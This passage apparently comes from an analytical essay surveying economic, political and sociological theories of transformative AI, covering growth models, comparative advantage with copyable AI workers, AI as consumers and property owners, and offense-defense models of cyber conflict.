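The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In private business, human improvement is 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and output grows by 3 percent, which gives a result of about 1. The computer industry has an automation rate of 4 percent and a result of about 2. Growth explodes if the result is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below 1.

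The more exact value for private business is 0.95, just below the limit. Growth then settles at 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. With σ = 0.5 instead of 0.3, the approximation gives 1.3, and growth eventually explodes on the slow path too. With σ = 0.1, it gives 0.8. An ordinary disagreement about one elasticity can therefore determine whether the model predicts steady growth or an explosion, even if it makes little difference to the predictions for the next few decades.

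### What could fix the elasticity

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour many times. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review that arrives at 0.3, one study that finds 0.4 to 0.5 and another 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. But the growth models require the elasticity between tasks, which is slightly different. When wages rise, firms give more tasks to machines, so capital and labour appear easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as an upper limit and choose a value from the low end.

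Another test is how spending on a task changes when its price falls sharply. If the elasticity is below 1, people buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it. Computing fits this pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, while computing power grew enormously.

The same test would be harder to interpret for AI. If AI's share of income rises, the elasticity could be above 1, or it could be below 1 while AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to make up for falling prices. To tell which is true, researchers would need to track prices and quantities for a fixed set of tasks that AI has already taken over. Translation might work, because firms have long bought it by the word.

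Even a good estimate of the elasticity from past machines may not apply to AI. A supermarket with faster tills still needs people to stack shelves, so studying its tills would suggest a low elasticity. But an online grocer with an automated warehouse needs neither cashiers nor shelves that customers can reach. Firms designed their current processes around human workers, and they could redesign them if machines could do nearly everything. The long-run elasticity would then be higher than the one in the data. Redesign would not replace people in tasks that customers want a person to do, so the old estimates may be more reliable for those tasks.

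Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human work. This holds for the limit that people place on growth by improving slowly, but energy or land could still hold output back. The blog predicts that robots will match human workers around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Its evidence is mostly about AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, and it assumes that this progress will extend to physical tasks. Jones points to the slow development of self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

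### Moll and Imas, Coey and the choice of model

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas agree that AI capabilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth. But they call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" within the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking first about how much wealth people will have. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year.

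They list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of moving their spending to goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

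The condition about spending is a weak-link argument applied to consumers. If robots make furniture almost free, a family may spend the savings on a house in a good location or on a private tutor, and cheaper furniture then adds less and less to growth. But some models don't require all five conditions. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version with frozen technology, growth reaches 30 percent without research progress, as long as AI workers are cheap enough.

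Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12 percent, so the bet is only a loose test of their view of the next few years.

Moll and Imas make no claim about the end of the century, so their view is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds, which run to 2100. Moll and Imas's baseline also lies between Jones and Tonetti's two paths, which Jones and Tonetti regard as extremes. The conflict with Bayesian Investor is sharper, because 30 percent growth by 2040 falls within the period Moll and Imas discuss.

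In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey criticises the slow path, arguing that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would direct research at the bottlenecks. This seems a strong objection, because Jones says that weak links earn high returns, and high returns attract research.

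Coey also points out that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves tractors, for example. He doubts that the values for research productivity will stay the same when AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work. This is the Lucas critique applied to research. He suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow through investment. They would change the result only if they could do the tasks that other machines do badly, because otherwise they would behave like more of the capital already in the model.

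Coey was writing about the January draft, which reports that output in 2040 would be only 4 percent higher than without the acceleration. In the March draft's fast path, machines everywhere improve much more quickly, which addresses part of his complaint, but new ideas still spread in a fixed pattern. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. At least one model has some of what he wants. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

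Some of these disagreements are about facts. Engineers will find out when robots can rewire an old house and how much those robots cost, and household surveys can show whether people shift their spending to goods that need human work. Historians of technology could check the ChatGPT answers behind Jones and Tonetti's automation rate, industry by industry. New evidence on any of these questions could bring forecasts closer together within a few years.

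Other disagreements are about the choice of model, such as whether to treat the list of tasks as fixed or to let research aim at bottlenecks. Past data give limited help, because a model can fit the history of automation without settling what happens to the last few human tasks. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about these tasks: that 3 percent of tasks will always need people, that the human share will shrink towards zero without reaching it, and that machines will eventually do everything. On the slow path, growth ends up close to the rate of human improvement, 0.5 percent a year, under the first assumption and explodes under the last, but the results under all three are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

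## Do the basic concepts of economics still apply?

The growth models disagree about bottlenecks and research, but they share assumptions that economists rarely state. They assume that people are the consumers, that people's wants stay roughly the same, and that people own whatever the machines produce. These assumptions have held in every economy that economists have studied. Some critics argue that capable AI could make them false, and that the usual models would then fail whatever numbers economists put into them.

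An economist's model reduces an economy to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Most of the thinking goes into deciding what to include, and the mathematics that follows is usually correct. An economist with different hunches could often have chosen other equations and reached a different conclusion through equally correct mathematics.

### Who consumes, and what they want

In a standard model, all economic value comes from what people want. Firms pursue profit only because it goes to human owners, who spend it. AI systems that owned assets and had their own goals would spend money too, and economists would have to count that as consumption. When a company buys electricity for an AI system it owns, statisticians record the electricity in the national accounts as a cost of production. If the system owned itself and paid for the same electricity out of its earnings, the purchase would look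 like final consumption, and measured GDP would be higher.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which human consumption disappears. Machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves too fast, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI. Economists normally expect competitive markets to prevent this kind of waste, because prices steer resources towards what people want. The result depends on buyers being unable to spot the mutants, so better inspection could prevent it.

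AI assistants that shop for people raise a more immediate problem. One assistant that buys the wrong coffee does no more harm than a careless shopper, but if millions make the same mistake, the price of that coffee goes up although nobody wants it more. Hadfield and Koh point out that prices stay reliable if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but copies of a single AI system would probably make similar mistakes.

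AI assistants can also misjudge what their users want. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on someone's behalf. If a good match depends on enough traits, searching an unlimited pool of slightly inaccurate clones gives a worse match than meeting two people in person.

Economists treat preferences as given. If someone chooses a train over a bus, economists infer that the train is better for that person, and they use such choices to judge whether a new railway is worth its cost. This reasoning works badly for five-year-olds, because parents can easily change what a young child wants. Adults might be in a similar position if they dealt every day with AI systems that understood them and the world far better than they did.

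Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, raises the same problem in his lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He cites a survey in which 74 percent of consumers in the Asia-Pacific region reported using AI tools to find, track or learn about products. The survey doesn't measure how much these tools change what people want. Economists have kept the assumption even though advertisers have long influenced preferences, so the criticism depends on AI being much more persuasive than advertising.

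### Property, firms and countable competitors

Most economic models assume that property rights will be enforced. Owning a flat or a share often means that a state or company lists the owner in a database and that courts and police will enforce that record. A forecast that people will live off their shares in AI companies therefore depends on assumptions about who will control the courts and police.

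AI systems that make contracts also need some legal standing. Hadfield and Koh discuss two solutions. Governments could require every AI agent to have a registered person or company that is responsible for its actions. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee, and someone who tells an agent to go and make a million dollars can foresee very little of what it will do. Or governments could make AI agents legal persons, like companies. The agents would then need assets that a court could seize, so they would become non-human owners, which standard economic models leave out.

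AI could also change which work firms do themselves and which they buy from others. In Ronald Coase's theory, a firm does a job itself when arranging it through the market would cost more. AI could make it cheaper to find suppliers, draft contracts and check deliveries, and Leigh suggests that firms may then buy in more of their work. But AI could also make large organisations easier to run. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which an economy of many specialised firms suddenly becomes one with a few giants operating across many industries as organisational costs fall. A growth model that assumes many competing firms could then get prices and wages wrong, even if it forecast output correctly.

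Competitors are harder to count when AI systems can be copied or merged. If a thousand shops let copies of one system set their prices, it is unclear whether they are a thousand competitors or one. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of a similar effect at German petrol stations after they began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

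Copying also changes a basic result of game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the theory predicts that both will betray if they play only once. But two programs that can read each other's code can each follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, otherwise betray". Neither gains by switching to betrayal, because the other would detect the changed code and betray it too. This makes cooperation stable, which would be bad for customers if the two programs belonged to rival sellers.

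### Labour, capital and falling costs

Firms can build capital, own it and accumulate as much as they can afford. Labour comes from people, who can learn new jobs or start a business, and whose number changes slowly. Companies could build and own highly capable AI like a machine, but it would learn and make decisions like a person. Critics think economists who classify it as capital come to imagine something like an injection-moulding machine, which will never found a company or compete with its owner. This is a fair criticism of how some economists think, but it is less fair to models of full automation, in which investment can buy digital workers.

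The critics also see a problem with supply and demand. When a population grows, wages need not fall in the long run, because the newcomers also buy things and start businesses. When factories make more of a product, they usually learn to make it more cheaply. AI workers would combine these two effects, so adding more of them would make each new one cheaper to produce without making their work less valuable. Making another would then always be profitable, so the critics conclude that the market for AI workers has no equilibrium.

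An economist can answer that at any moment, supply still equals demand at some price, and that many models let this price change over time. Chips and electricity might also become more expensive as demand for them grows. The critics expect engineers to find ways around such shortages, but that takes time. The loop they describe is the same one that produces explosive growth in models of full automation, and those models still have an equilibrium. So the concept of equilibrium still applies, though prices and quantities may not settle near present levels.

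The third complaint is that economists use GDP growth to measure how much the world changes. If AI made expert advice almost free but regulation kept housing and medical treatment expensive, daily life could change enormously while GDP grew modestly. A forecast of low growth therefore doesn't imply that little will change, although GDP would probably reflect the change if AI transformed most industries.

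### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Economists often use comparative advantage to argue that people will still have work when machines are better at everything. Suppose Ruth and Ben translate documents, and every page then needs proofreading.

| | Pages translated in a full day | Pages proofread in a full day | Finished pages a day, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 12 | 24 | 8 |
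| Ben | 2 | 12 | 1.7 |

Ruth is better than Ben at both translating and proofreading. Working separately, they finish 9.7 pages a day. If Ruth only translates and Ben only proofreads, they finish 12. At $20 a page, they earn $240 together, compared with $160 for Ruth alone and $34 for Ben alone. If Ruth pays Ben between $34 and $80 a day, both are better off.

This works because Ruth's time is limited. She gives up translating one page to proofread two. Ben gives up translating only a third of a page to proofread the same two, so he has a comparative advantage in proofreading even though Ruth proofreads twice as fast.

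Suppose an AI system has Ruth's abilities, and anyone can run as many copies as they like for $3 a day each. A firm that needs more proofreading can then start another copy instead of taking one away from translation. The new copy proofreads 24 pages a day for $3, or 12.5 cents a page, so Ben's 12 pages are worth $1.50 a day. If he translated instead, his two pages would be worth 50 cents. The theorem still holds, since Ben has a comparative advantage in proofreading and an employer gains by hiring him for less than $1.50 a day, but he cannot live on that wage.

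The most that an employer would pay is:

highest wage = cost of running a copy × (person's output ÷ copy's output)

The output ratio is for the task where the person does best compared with the machine. For Ben, this gives $3 × 12/24, or $1.50. If explaining the work and correcting his mistakes cost the employer $2 a day, nobody would hire him. Growiec (2025) likewise concludes in *The Hardware-Software Framework* that in an economy with transformative AI, people would find work only as long as they could compete with AI on price.

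Whether Ben can live on a low wage also depends on prices. An AI copy working alone finishes eight pages for $3, or 37.5 cents a page. Ben's $1.50 therefore buys four pages, more than the 1.7 he could make himself. If food and housing became cheaper in the same proportion, he would be better off than when he worked alone. His wage falls below subsistence only if necessities stay expensive, perhaps because they require land or energy that AI companies also want.

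Computing power also has to be plentiful. If a shortage of chips raised the cost of running a copy to $200 a day, Ben could earn up to $100. Comparative advantage will therefore keep wages high only if AI workers stay expensive or customers insist on people. Artists still hire live models even though photographs cost almost nothing, and in work of that kind the price of AI doesn't limit wages.

Finally, the critics argue that the theorem compares trade only with having no contact, and not with using force. Colonial powers often took land they could have bought, and a model that contains only voluntary exchange cannot show when a stronger party would do the same.

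### How much of the criticism holds

In one version of the criticism, a hypothetical analysis takes for granted the answers to ten questions, any of which could overturn its result, and each answer independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent.

This calculation treats the answers as independent, but some would tend to be right or wrong together, because whether AI systems consume, own property and act as separate agents depends partly on whether they remain tools. If all ten answers depended on that one question, the chance would be 60 percent. If the answers were independent but only three of them could change the result, it would be 22 percent.

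Errors can also cancel out. If each wrong answer reverses a yes-or-no forecast, the forecast is correct whenever the number of wrong answers is even. With ten independent answers, this happens about half the time. The 0.6 percent figure is wrong in this case, but the warning behind it is still justified because the forecast is no better than a coin toss.

The predictions of explosive growth and a falling labour share hold up fairly well when the models' assumptions change. Machines that build machines increase output no matter who consumes it, and in Ely and Szentes's model economic activity continues after people have stopped consuming.

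Some arguments against rapid growth are easier to challenge. One of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth is that someone buys the output. AI systems that spent money on their own projects would count as buyers, and so would owners who spent their profits on rockets instead of furniture. Weak demand from human consumers would then do less to hold growth back.

Conclusions about welfare are the most likely to fail. Economists usually treat growth as good for people because people consume the output and choose what they want. But GDP could grow quickly even if either of these stopped being true.

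Economists can deal with this by broadening or narrowing their analysis. A broad analysis of a question about property also covers government and even military technology. A narrow one studies a single mechanism and states clearly where its results apply. Both are legitimate, but a narrow result is misleading when people use it to forecast the whole economy.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) openly limit their analysis. They specify the technology but deliberately leave preferences and market structure open, and their main conclusions are for AI aligned with human interests. They find that income shifts to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital, so only policies that target this capital would reduce inequality. They add that whether the rest of the income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems makes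 no difference to inequality within a country. Their policy advice also depends on the government being able to tax the owners, which they assume.

### Hardware, software and other repairs

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, replace labour and capital with two other categories. Hardware is everything that performs physical action, including muscles, machines and computer chips. Software is the instructions for that action, whether from human thought or a program. Production always needs both, and more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of the other. Within each category, however, technology can replace people at any single task, as when a crane replaces arms or a program replaces a clerk.

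The textbook model with capital and labour is a special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. The new categories also separate mechanisation, where machines replace physical labour, from automation, where software replaces thought. The Industrial Revolution shows that people could move into mental work when machines took over physical work, but it provides no evidence about what happens when machines take over mental work too. The decades since about 1980 provide some evidence, but software has so far replaced only part of human thinking.

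Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka find that in the United States from 1968 to 2019, machines supplied a growing share of hardware and programs supplied a growing share of software. But the growth of human skills and knowledge contributed most to GDP growth, followed by digital software.

The model's predictions for transformative AI depend on how human thought and AI combine. The 2026 paper on redistribution uses this formula:

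cognitive input = (β × H^ω + (1 − β) × AI^ω)^(1/ω)

H is human cognitive work and β is its weight. If ω is negative, human thinking is a weak link that limits how much AI can add, as in the growth models. If ω is 1, human and AI work add up, and more AI always helps. Growiec expects the change from a negative to a positive ω to raise growth roughly tenfold, eventually to the growth rate of computing power, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a stronger result, that fully automating either production or research is enough for growth to explode.

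The change in ω is an assumption about what transformative AI can do, and data up to 2019 cannot confirm it. The 2024 paper also treats energy and raw materials as free and unlimited, which makes rapid growth easier to achieve. The new categories solve the problem of classifying AI as labour or capital, but the assumptions about consumers, preferences and property remain.

Leigh's lecture covers more ground. He goes through eight assumptions and suggests what might become scarce if AI weakens them.

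| Field | Usual assumption | What may become scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology raises productivity across the board | Tasks that resist automation |
| Labour markets | Education indicates scarce thinking skills | Judgement under uncertainty |
| Education | People who can do a task have learned it | Reliable measures of skill |
| Contracts | Incentives keep people in line | Well-specified goals for software |
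| Professional advice | Expert information is scarce | People who accept responsibility |
| Welfare | Choices reveal existing preferences | Reliable evidence of wellbeing |
| Innovation | Good ideas are rare | The ability to select among ideas |
| Trade | Countries rely on their own workers' skills | Institutions that combine people and AI well |

Economists might extend the existing theory of contracts to cover AI agents. An employer who cannot watch a salesman all day pays him commission to encourage effort. A software agent does not need that incentive, but it may put its full effort into a badly described goal. The employer still has to delegate, but the difficulty shifts from motivating the agent to telling it exactly what to do.

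Some of Leigh's evidence is weak. He argues that access to AI is spreading beyond rich countries, because India accounts for 16.5 percent of ChatGPT's visitors but only 3 to 4 percent of world GDP. But India has about 18 percent of the world's people, so its share of visitors is close to its share of the population. Visitor numbers also don't show how much skilled work people do with ChatGPT.

Leigh wants to extend economic theory rather than discard it, and his list works well for AI that people use as a tool. But he mostly assumes that only people will supply judgement, responsibility and the selection of ideas, as they do today. He also leaves out AI systems that own property or act as consumers.

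Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes judging economic activity by its lasting contribution to people's ability to live well, using prices and GDP only as partial evidence. This would address the problem of preferences that AI systems help to create. Ruan deliberately leaves the equations for later, so forecasters cannot yet use the theory in place of GDP.

### Why economists have published so little

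Two months into the covid pandemic, almost a third of the working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading outlet for new economics research, were related to covid. AI has not prompted a comparable shift in research, Hindustan Times reports. Even in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, the NBER published more papers on covid than on AI.

Many economists prefer to study subjects other than AI, partly because they lack data on its effects. Covid changed employment and spending within weeks, while average unemployment in rich countries is about the same as when ChatGPT came out, and GDP statistics contain almost nothing specific to AI. Economists also know from history that new technologies usually raise incomes slowly.

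Growiec complains that papers on transformative AI are very hard to publish because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and journal editors avoid risks, while papers that make small changes to established models are much easier to get accepted. If his experience is typical, the published literature overstates how much economists agree with the usual assumptions, because papers that drop them are less likely to appear.

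joelbkr, in *Economists, mobilize*, urges economists to work on AI even if colleagues think they are cranks. The post quotes Cunningham's view that there is a more than 10 percent chance of AI surpassing people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and that economists should respond with the urgency they would give to a world war or a pandemic. The argument doesn't require confidence that such AI will arrive, since even a 10 percent chance of so large a change would justify much more research.

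By The Economist's rough count, a few dozen economists have moved to AI companies, which offer better data and higher pay. These companies have an interest in research that makes AI look useful and safe. Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, reportedly frustrated by limits on what he could publish.

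## Theories of politics, institutions and conflict

AI could also change who holds power, how governments treat citizens, and how safe companies and countries are from attack. Economists who disagree about growth can put different numbers into the same formula, but political scientists and sociologists have few such formulas. Most of their work on AI consists of concepts, historical comparisons and questions, although research on attack and defence uses explicit models.

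### AI as a social technology

In his newsletter *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares AI with markets and bureaucracies. All three condense a great deal of information into a form people can act on. When frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee harvest, beans cost more, and a café owner in Oslo buys fewer without hearing about the frost. A census reduces millions of households to a few categories that a ministry can use for planning. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, condense an enormous amount of human writing, which users can draw on by asking ordinary questions.

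An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute develops this idea and recommends studying which information an AI system discards and who gains or loses as a result. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, mixed good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

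Farrell offers this view as an alternative to predictions of imminent superintelligence and the idea that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly. In his view, AI is a means by which people deal with one another, and the Knight Institute essay calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The theory would need major changes if AI systems came to own property or pursue their own goals.

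### Which predictions follow

The firmest prediction is that AI will do less well in unusual cases, because developers train models to perform well on average, accepting worse results in rare cases to get better results in common ones. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 comments on a new building rule, and one fire officer points out that the rule would block an escape route. An AI summary may report the common complaints accurately but leave out the fire officer's warning. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, quoted in the essay, expects AI to be of little use for learning things that are both specific and new.

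This argument doesn't show how large the loss would be. Better models could make such mistakes much rarer, and clerks reading 10,000 comments also miss things. The essay replies that an official who meets an odd case can rethink the rule, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training. This reply seems more convincing for older classification software than for language models, because officials can ask a language model to look for odd cases.

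The theory also predicts that people will try to manipulate any AI system that their superiors use to judge them. Senior officials in China have judged provincial officials by statistics such as GDP growth, and the provincial officials have doctored the figures in response. If language models wrote the assessments, provincial officials could tell their staff to fill the files with flattering documents. The essay doesn't predict whether such manipulation would succeed, because that depends on details of the technology and on how people respond.

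The essay takes a similar view of dictatorship. AI lets a government watch far more people, but punishing open dissent suppresses the behaviour that an AI system would need as training data to predict unrest. The essay concludes that nobody really knows whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier expect AI that matches or exceeds human decision-making to remove many of the limits of human bureaucracy, which could strengthen control from the top. The essay criticizing them argues that officials constantly choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The US War Production Board, for example, had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and an algorithm can't find the best balance until someone decides how much each is worth.

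This is a good argument against the idea that AI could make politics unnecessary. It is weaker against the fear that AI would strengthen a dictator, who might be happy to make these choices himself and have AI apply them everywhere. But he would still have to say what he wanted in thousands of situations he had never thought about.

The essay makes one overall forecast, which it calls a "hesitant bet": bureaucracies that use language models will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope. Nobody can see exactly what a model discards, so leaders will struggle to steer it precisely, and citizens will struggle to explain how it harms them. The forecast has no date and no measure of control, so it would be hard to tell whether it had come true.

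Farrell thinks the social sciences are far from ready to study these questions. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, he points out that their disciplines grew out of nineteenth-century upheavals, when economists developed theories of capitalism and political scientists developed theories of the state. No comparable discipline exists for AI, and too few researchers in the existing ones work on it. Researchers would need to find out, for example, when AI compensates for a bureaucracy's blind spots and when it makes them worse.

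### Nelson's programme for sociology

In *Field Theory*, an essay in the journal Daedalus, Alondra Nelson (2026) sets social scientists three tasks: renewing their theories of technology and society, studying AI itself, and examining how AI changes their own research. Nelson starts from three earlier thinkers. Max Weber described how factories and bureaucracies confined people within systems of calculation. W. E. B. Du Bois asked who benefits from new machines, and Herbert Marcuse argued that technology can narrow what people are able to imagine.

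Nelson's essay consists mostly of questions, such as when algorithms deepen inequality and when they could reduce it. She writes that the full theory "remains to be built" and that AI's effects are not predetermined. But she does predict that AI systems will entrench existing inequalities if they are left to markets and technical optimization. Du Bois made a similar argument in 1902, when he documented how automation displaced Black craftspeople who lacked political protection.

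Researchers could test her prediction by comparing places that introduced an AI system with safeguards to places that introduced the same system without them. They would have to define the safeguards in advance, or they could credit any fall in inequality to some safeguard.

Some of the work that Nelson cites has more specific implications. Marion Fourcade and Farrell argue that rituals such as writing recommendation letters change their meaning when AI does the writing. If they are right, we should expect employers to give such letters less weight as AI-written ones become common, and hiring records could show whether this happens.

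### A model of attack and defence

Cunningham lists several conflicts in which AI could help both sides, including hacking, media manipulation and drone warfare. He wants a common theory of who would gain, and says economists have shown very little interest in developing one. The closest work he knows of is *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more.

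Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more, although people often describe it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, $6 million may not be enough to overcome one that cost $2 million. A wall along half a border, for example, is of little use because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length can make it far more than twice as effective.

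Their model of hacking applies the same idea to flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. If the software has N flaws, and A and D are the numbers that attacker and defender can each expect to find, the expected number of usable flaws is:

A × (N − D) ÷ N, for A and D up to N

If an attacker and a defender each find one of ten flaws, the attacker can use an average of 0.9 flaws. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, and falls to zero if each finds all ten.

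The same reasoning gives the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose the attacker finds each flaw with probability p, and the defender finds and patches each flaw in time with the same probability. A given flaw is then usable with probability p(1 − p). If one usable flaw is enough, the attacker succeeds with probability:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| p for both sides | Average number of usable flaws out of 10 | Attacker's chance with 10 flaws | Attacker's chance with 100 flaws |
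|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% | 63% |

When each side has only a small chance, p, of finding any given flaw, the two rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly give the attacker more flaws to use. When p is high, the defender finds nearly all of them. Greater ability on both sides therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later. But the defender is no better off when p is 0.9 than when it is 0.1, and programs with many flaws stay vulnerable until p is much higher.

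Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a large enough army can cover the whole front, but they don't expect it for missiles. If each defensive missile has an 80 percent chance of stopping an incoming one, then on average two get through when each side fires ten, and 20 get through when each side fires 100. To change this, defenders would have to fill the sky with missiles, which would get in one another's way.

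### Why the model cannot date the turn

In this model, the advantage starts to shift back towards the defender at p = 0.5. To predict when that will happen, we would need to know p today, and therefore how many flaws nobody has found yet. A company that fixes 500 flaws has found half of them if there were 1,000, but only a twentieth if there were 10,000.

Researchers could estimate p from how often both sides find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND suggesting that this is rare, though they don't consider it conclusive. If p was low at the time, better tools should help attackers at first. However, the model assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws even when p is low, which would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

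The model also treats every flaw as sufficient for an attack, although some attacks require several. If an attacker needs two of the ten flaws, the chance of success at p = 0.1 falls from 61 to 23 percent.

Slow patching matters more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy to install security updates within two weeks. Many poorly defended firms have been safe because skilled attackers were scarce, and AI could remove this protection. If attackers and defenders each find a flaw with probability p, but defenders install only a third of patches in time, attackers can use the flaw with probability p(1 − p/3). This probability keeps rising until p reaches 1, so the advantage never shifts back to the defender. In this version of the model, it shifts back only if defenders install more than half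 of the patches in time.

The model also assumes that no new flaws appear. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) lets new flaws keep appearing and treats finding and patching them as separate steps. Attackers who target a flaw attract others until someone patches it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and the rate at which they can patch them, after allowing for new flaws.

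| | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Effective patching rate | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Both sides twice as capable | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no limit |

Attacker growth more than triples because attackers attract others twice as fast but don't leave any faster. The average then becomes infinite because a few flaws stay undiscovered long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers. In this example, making both sides even more capable by the same factor never makes the average finite again. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the average stays finite in another version of the model, where attackers lose interest in a flaw over time.

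Some field evidence suggests that AI favours cyber defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, which gave a few large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

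But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws. Project Glasswing also gave defenders a head start, which should help them at any level of p. In the ten-flaw model, raising only the defender's p from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the attacker's chance from 61 to 57 percent, while raising both sides' p to 0.2 increases it to 83 percent. Mosk's results therefore can't show what will happen once attackers have similar tools.

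In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects AI that finds software flaws to favour defenders eventually. He thinks the transition, in 2026 and 2027, will be difficult because patches reach users slowly. His model supports this order of events, but the dates depend on his judgement about the speed of AI progress and patching.

### Why these theories are harder to test

Researchers don't agree on what the "balance" between attack and defence means, whereas economists broadly agree on how to measure output and wages, even if the measures have faults. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to stability, the extent of damage, vulnerability or difficulty. If AI made attacks more frequent but less damaging, one researcher could say that it favoured attackers and another that it favoured defenders.

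Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defend the concept against critics who say it has no accepted definition and can't be measured. They measure the balance by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. This comparison works for land wars but has no obvious equivalent for media manipulation.

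Even if we could measure the balance between attack and defence well, we wouldn't know how it affects people's lives. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, countries are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off when attackers have a moderate one, because they then spend heavily on deterrence and still fight large wars. A large advantage for attackers makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and cheaper. A shift towards attackers could therefore make countries better or worse off, depending on where the balance started.

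The data are also worse than in economics. Firms record what they pay their staff, but attackers hide the security flaws they find, and governments hide their weapons and weaknesses. Economists can compare thousands of similar firms, while someone studying how AI affects one-party states has only a few cases, which differ in many other ways.

Finally, people act on predictions. If a warning about hacking persuades companies to patch faster, the attacks may never happen, and the warning will look wrong even if it was justified. Economic forecasts can have the same problem, but economists can often look for markets where nobody acted on the forecast. Researchers studying a national government have no such comparison group.

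Acting on a prediction can also make it look right. The Knight Institute essay reports a conversation with someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government. When asked whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security, this person said it wouldn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. An agency that fires its experts for this reason may come to depend on AI even if the prediction was wrong.

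## Comparison with past technologies

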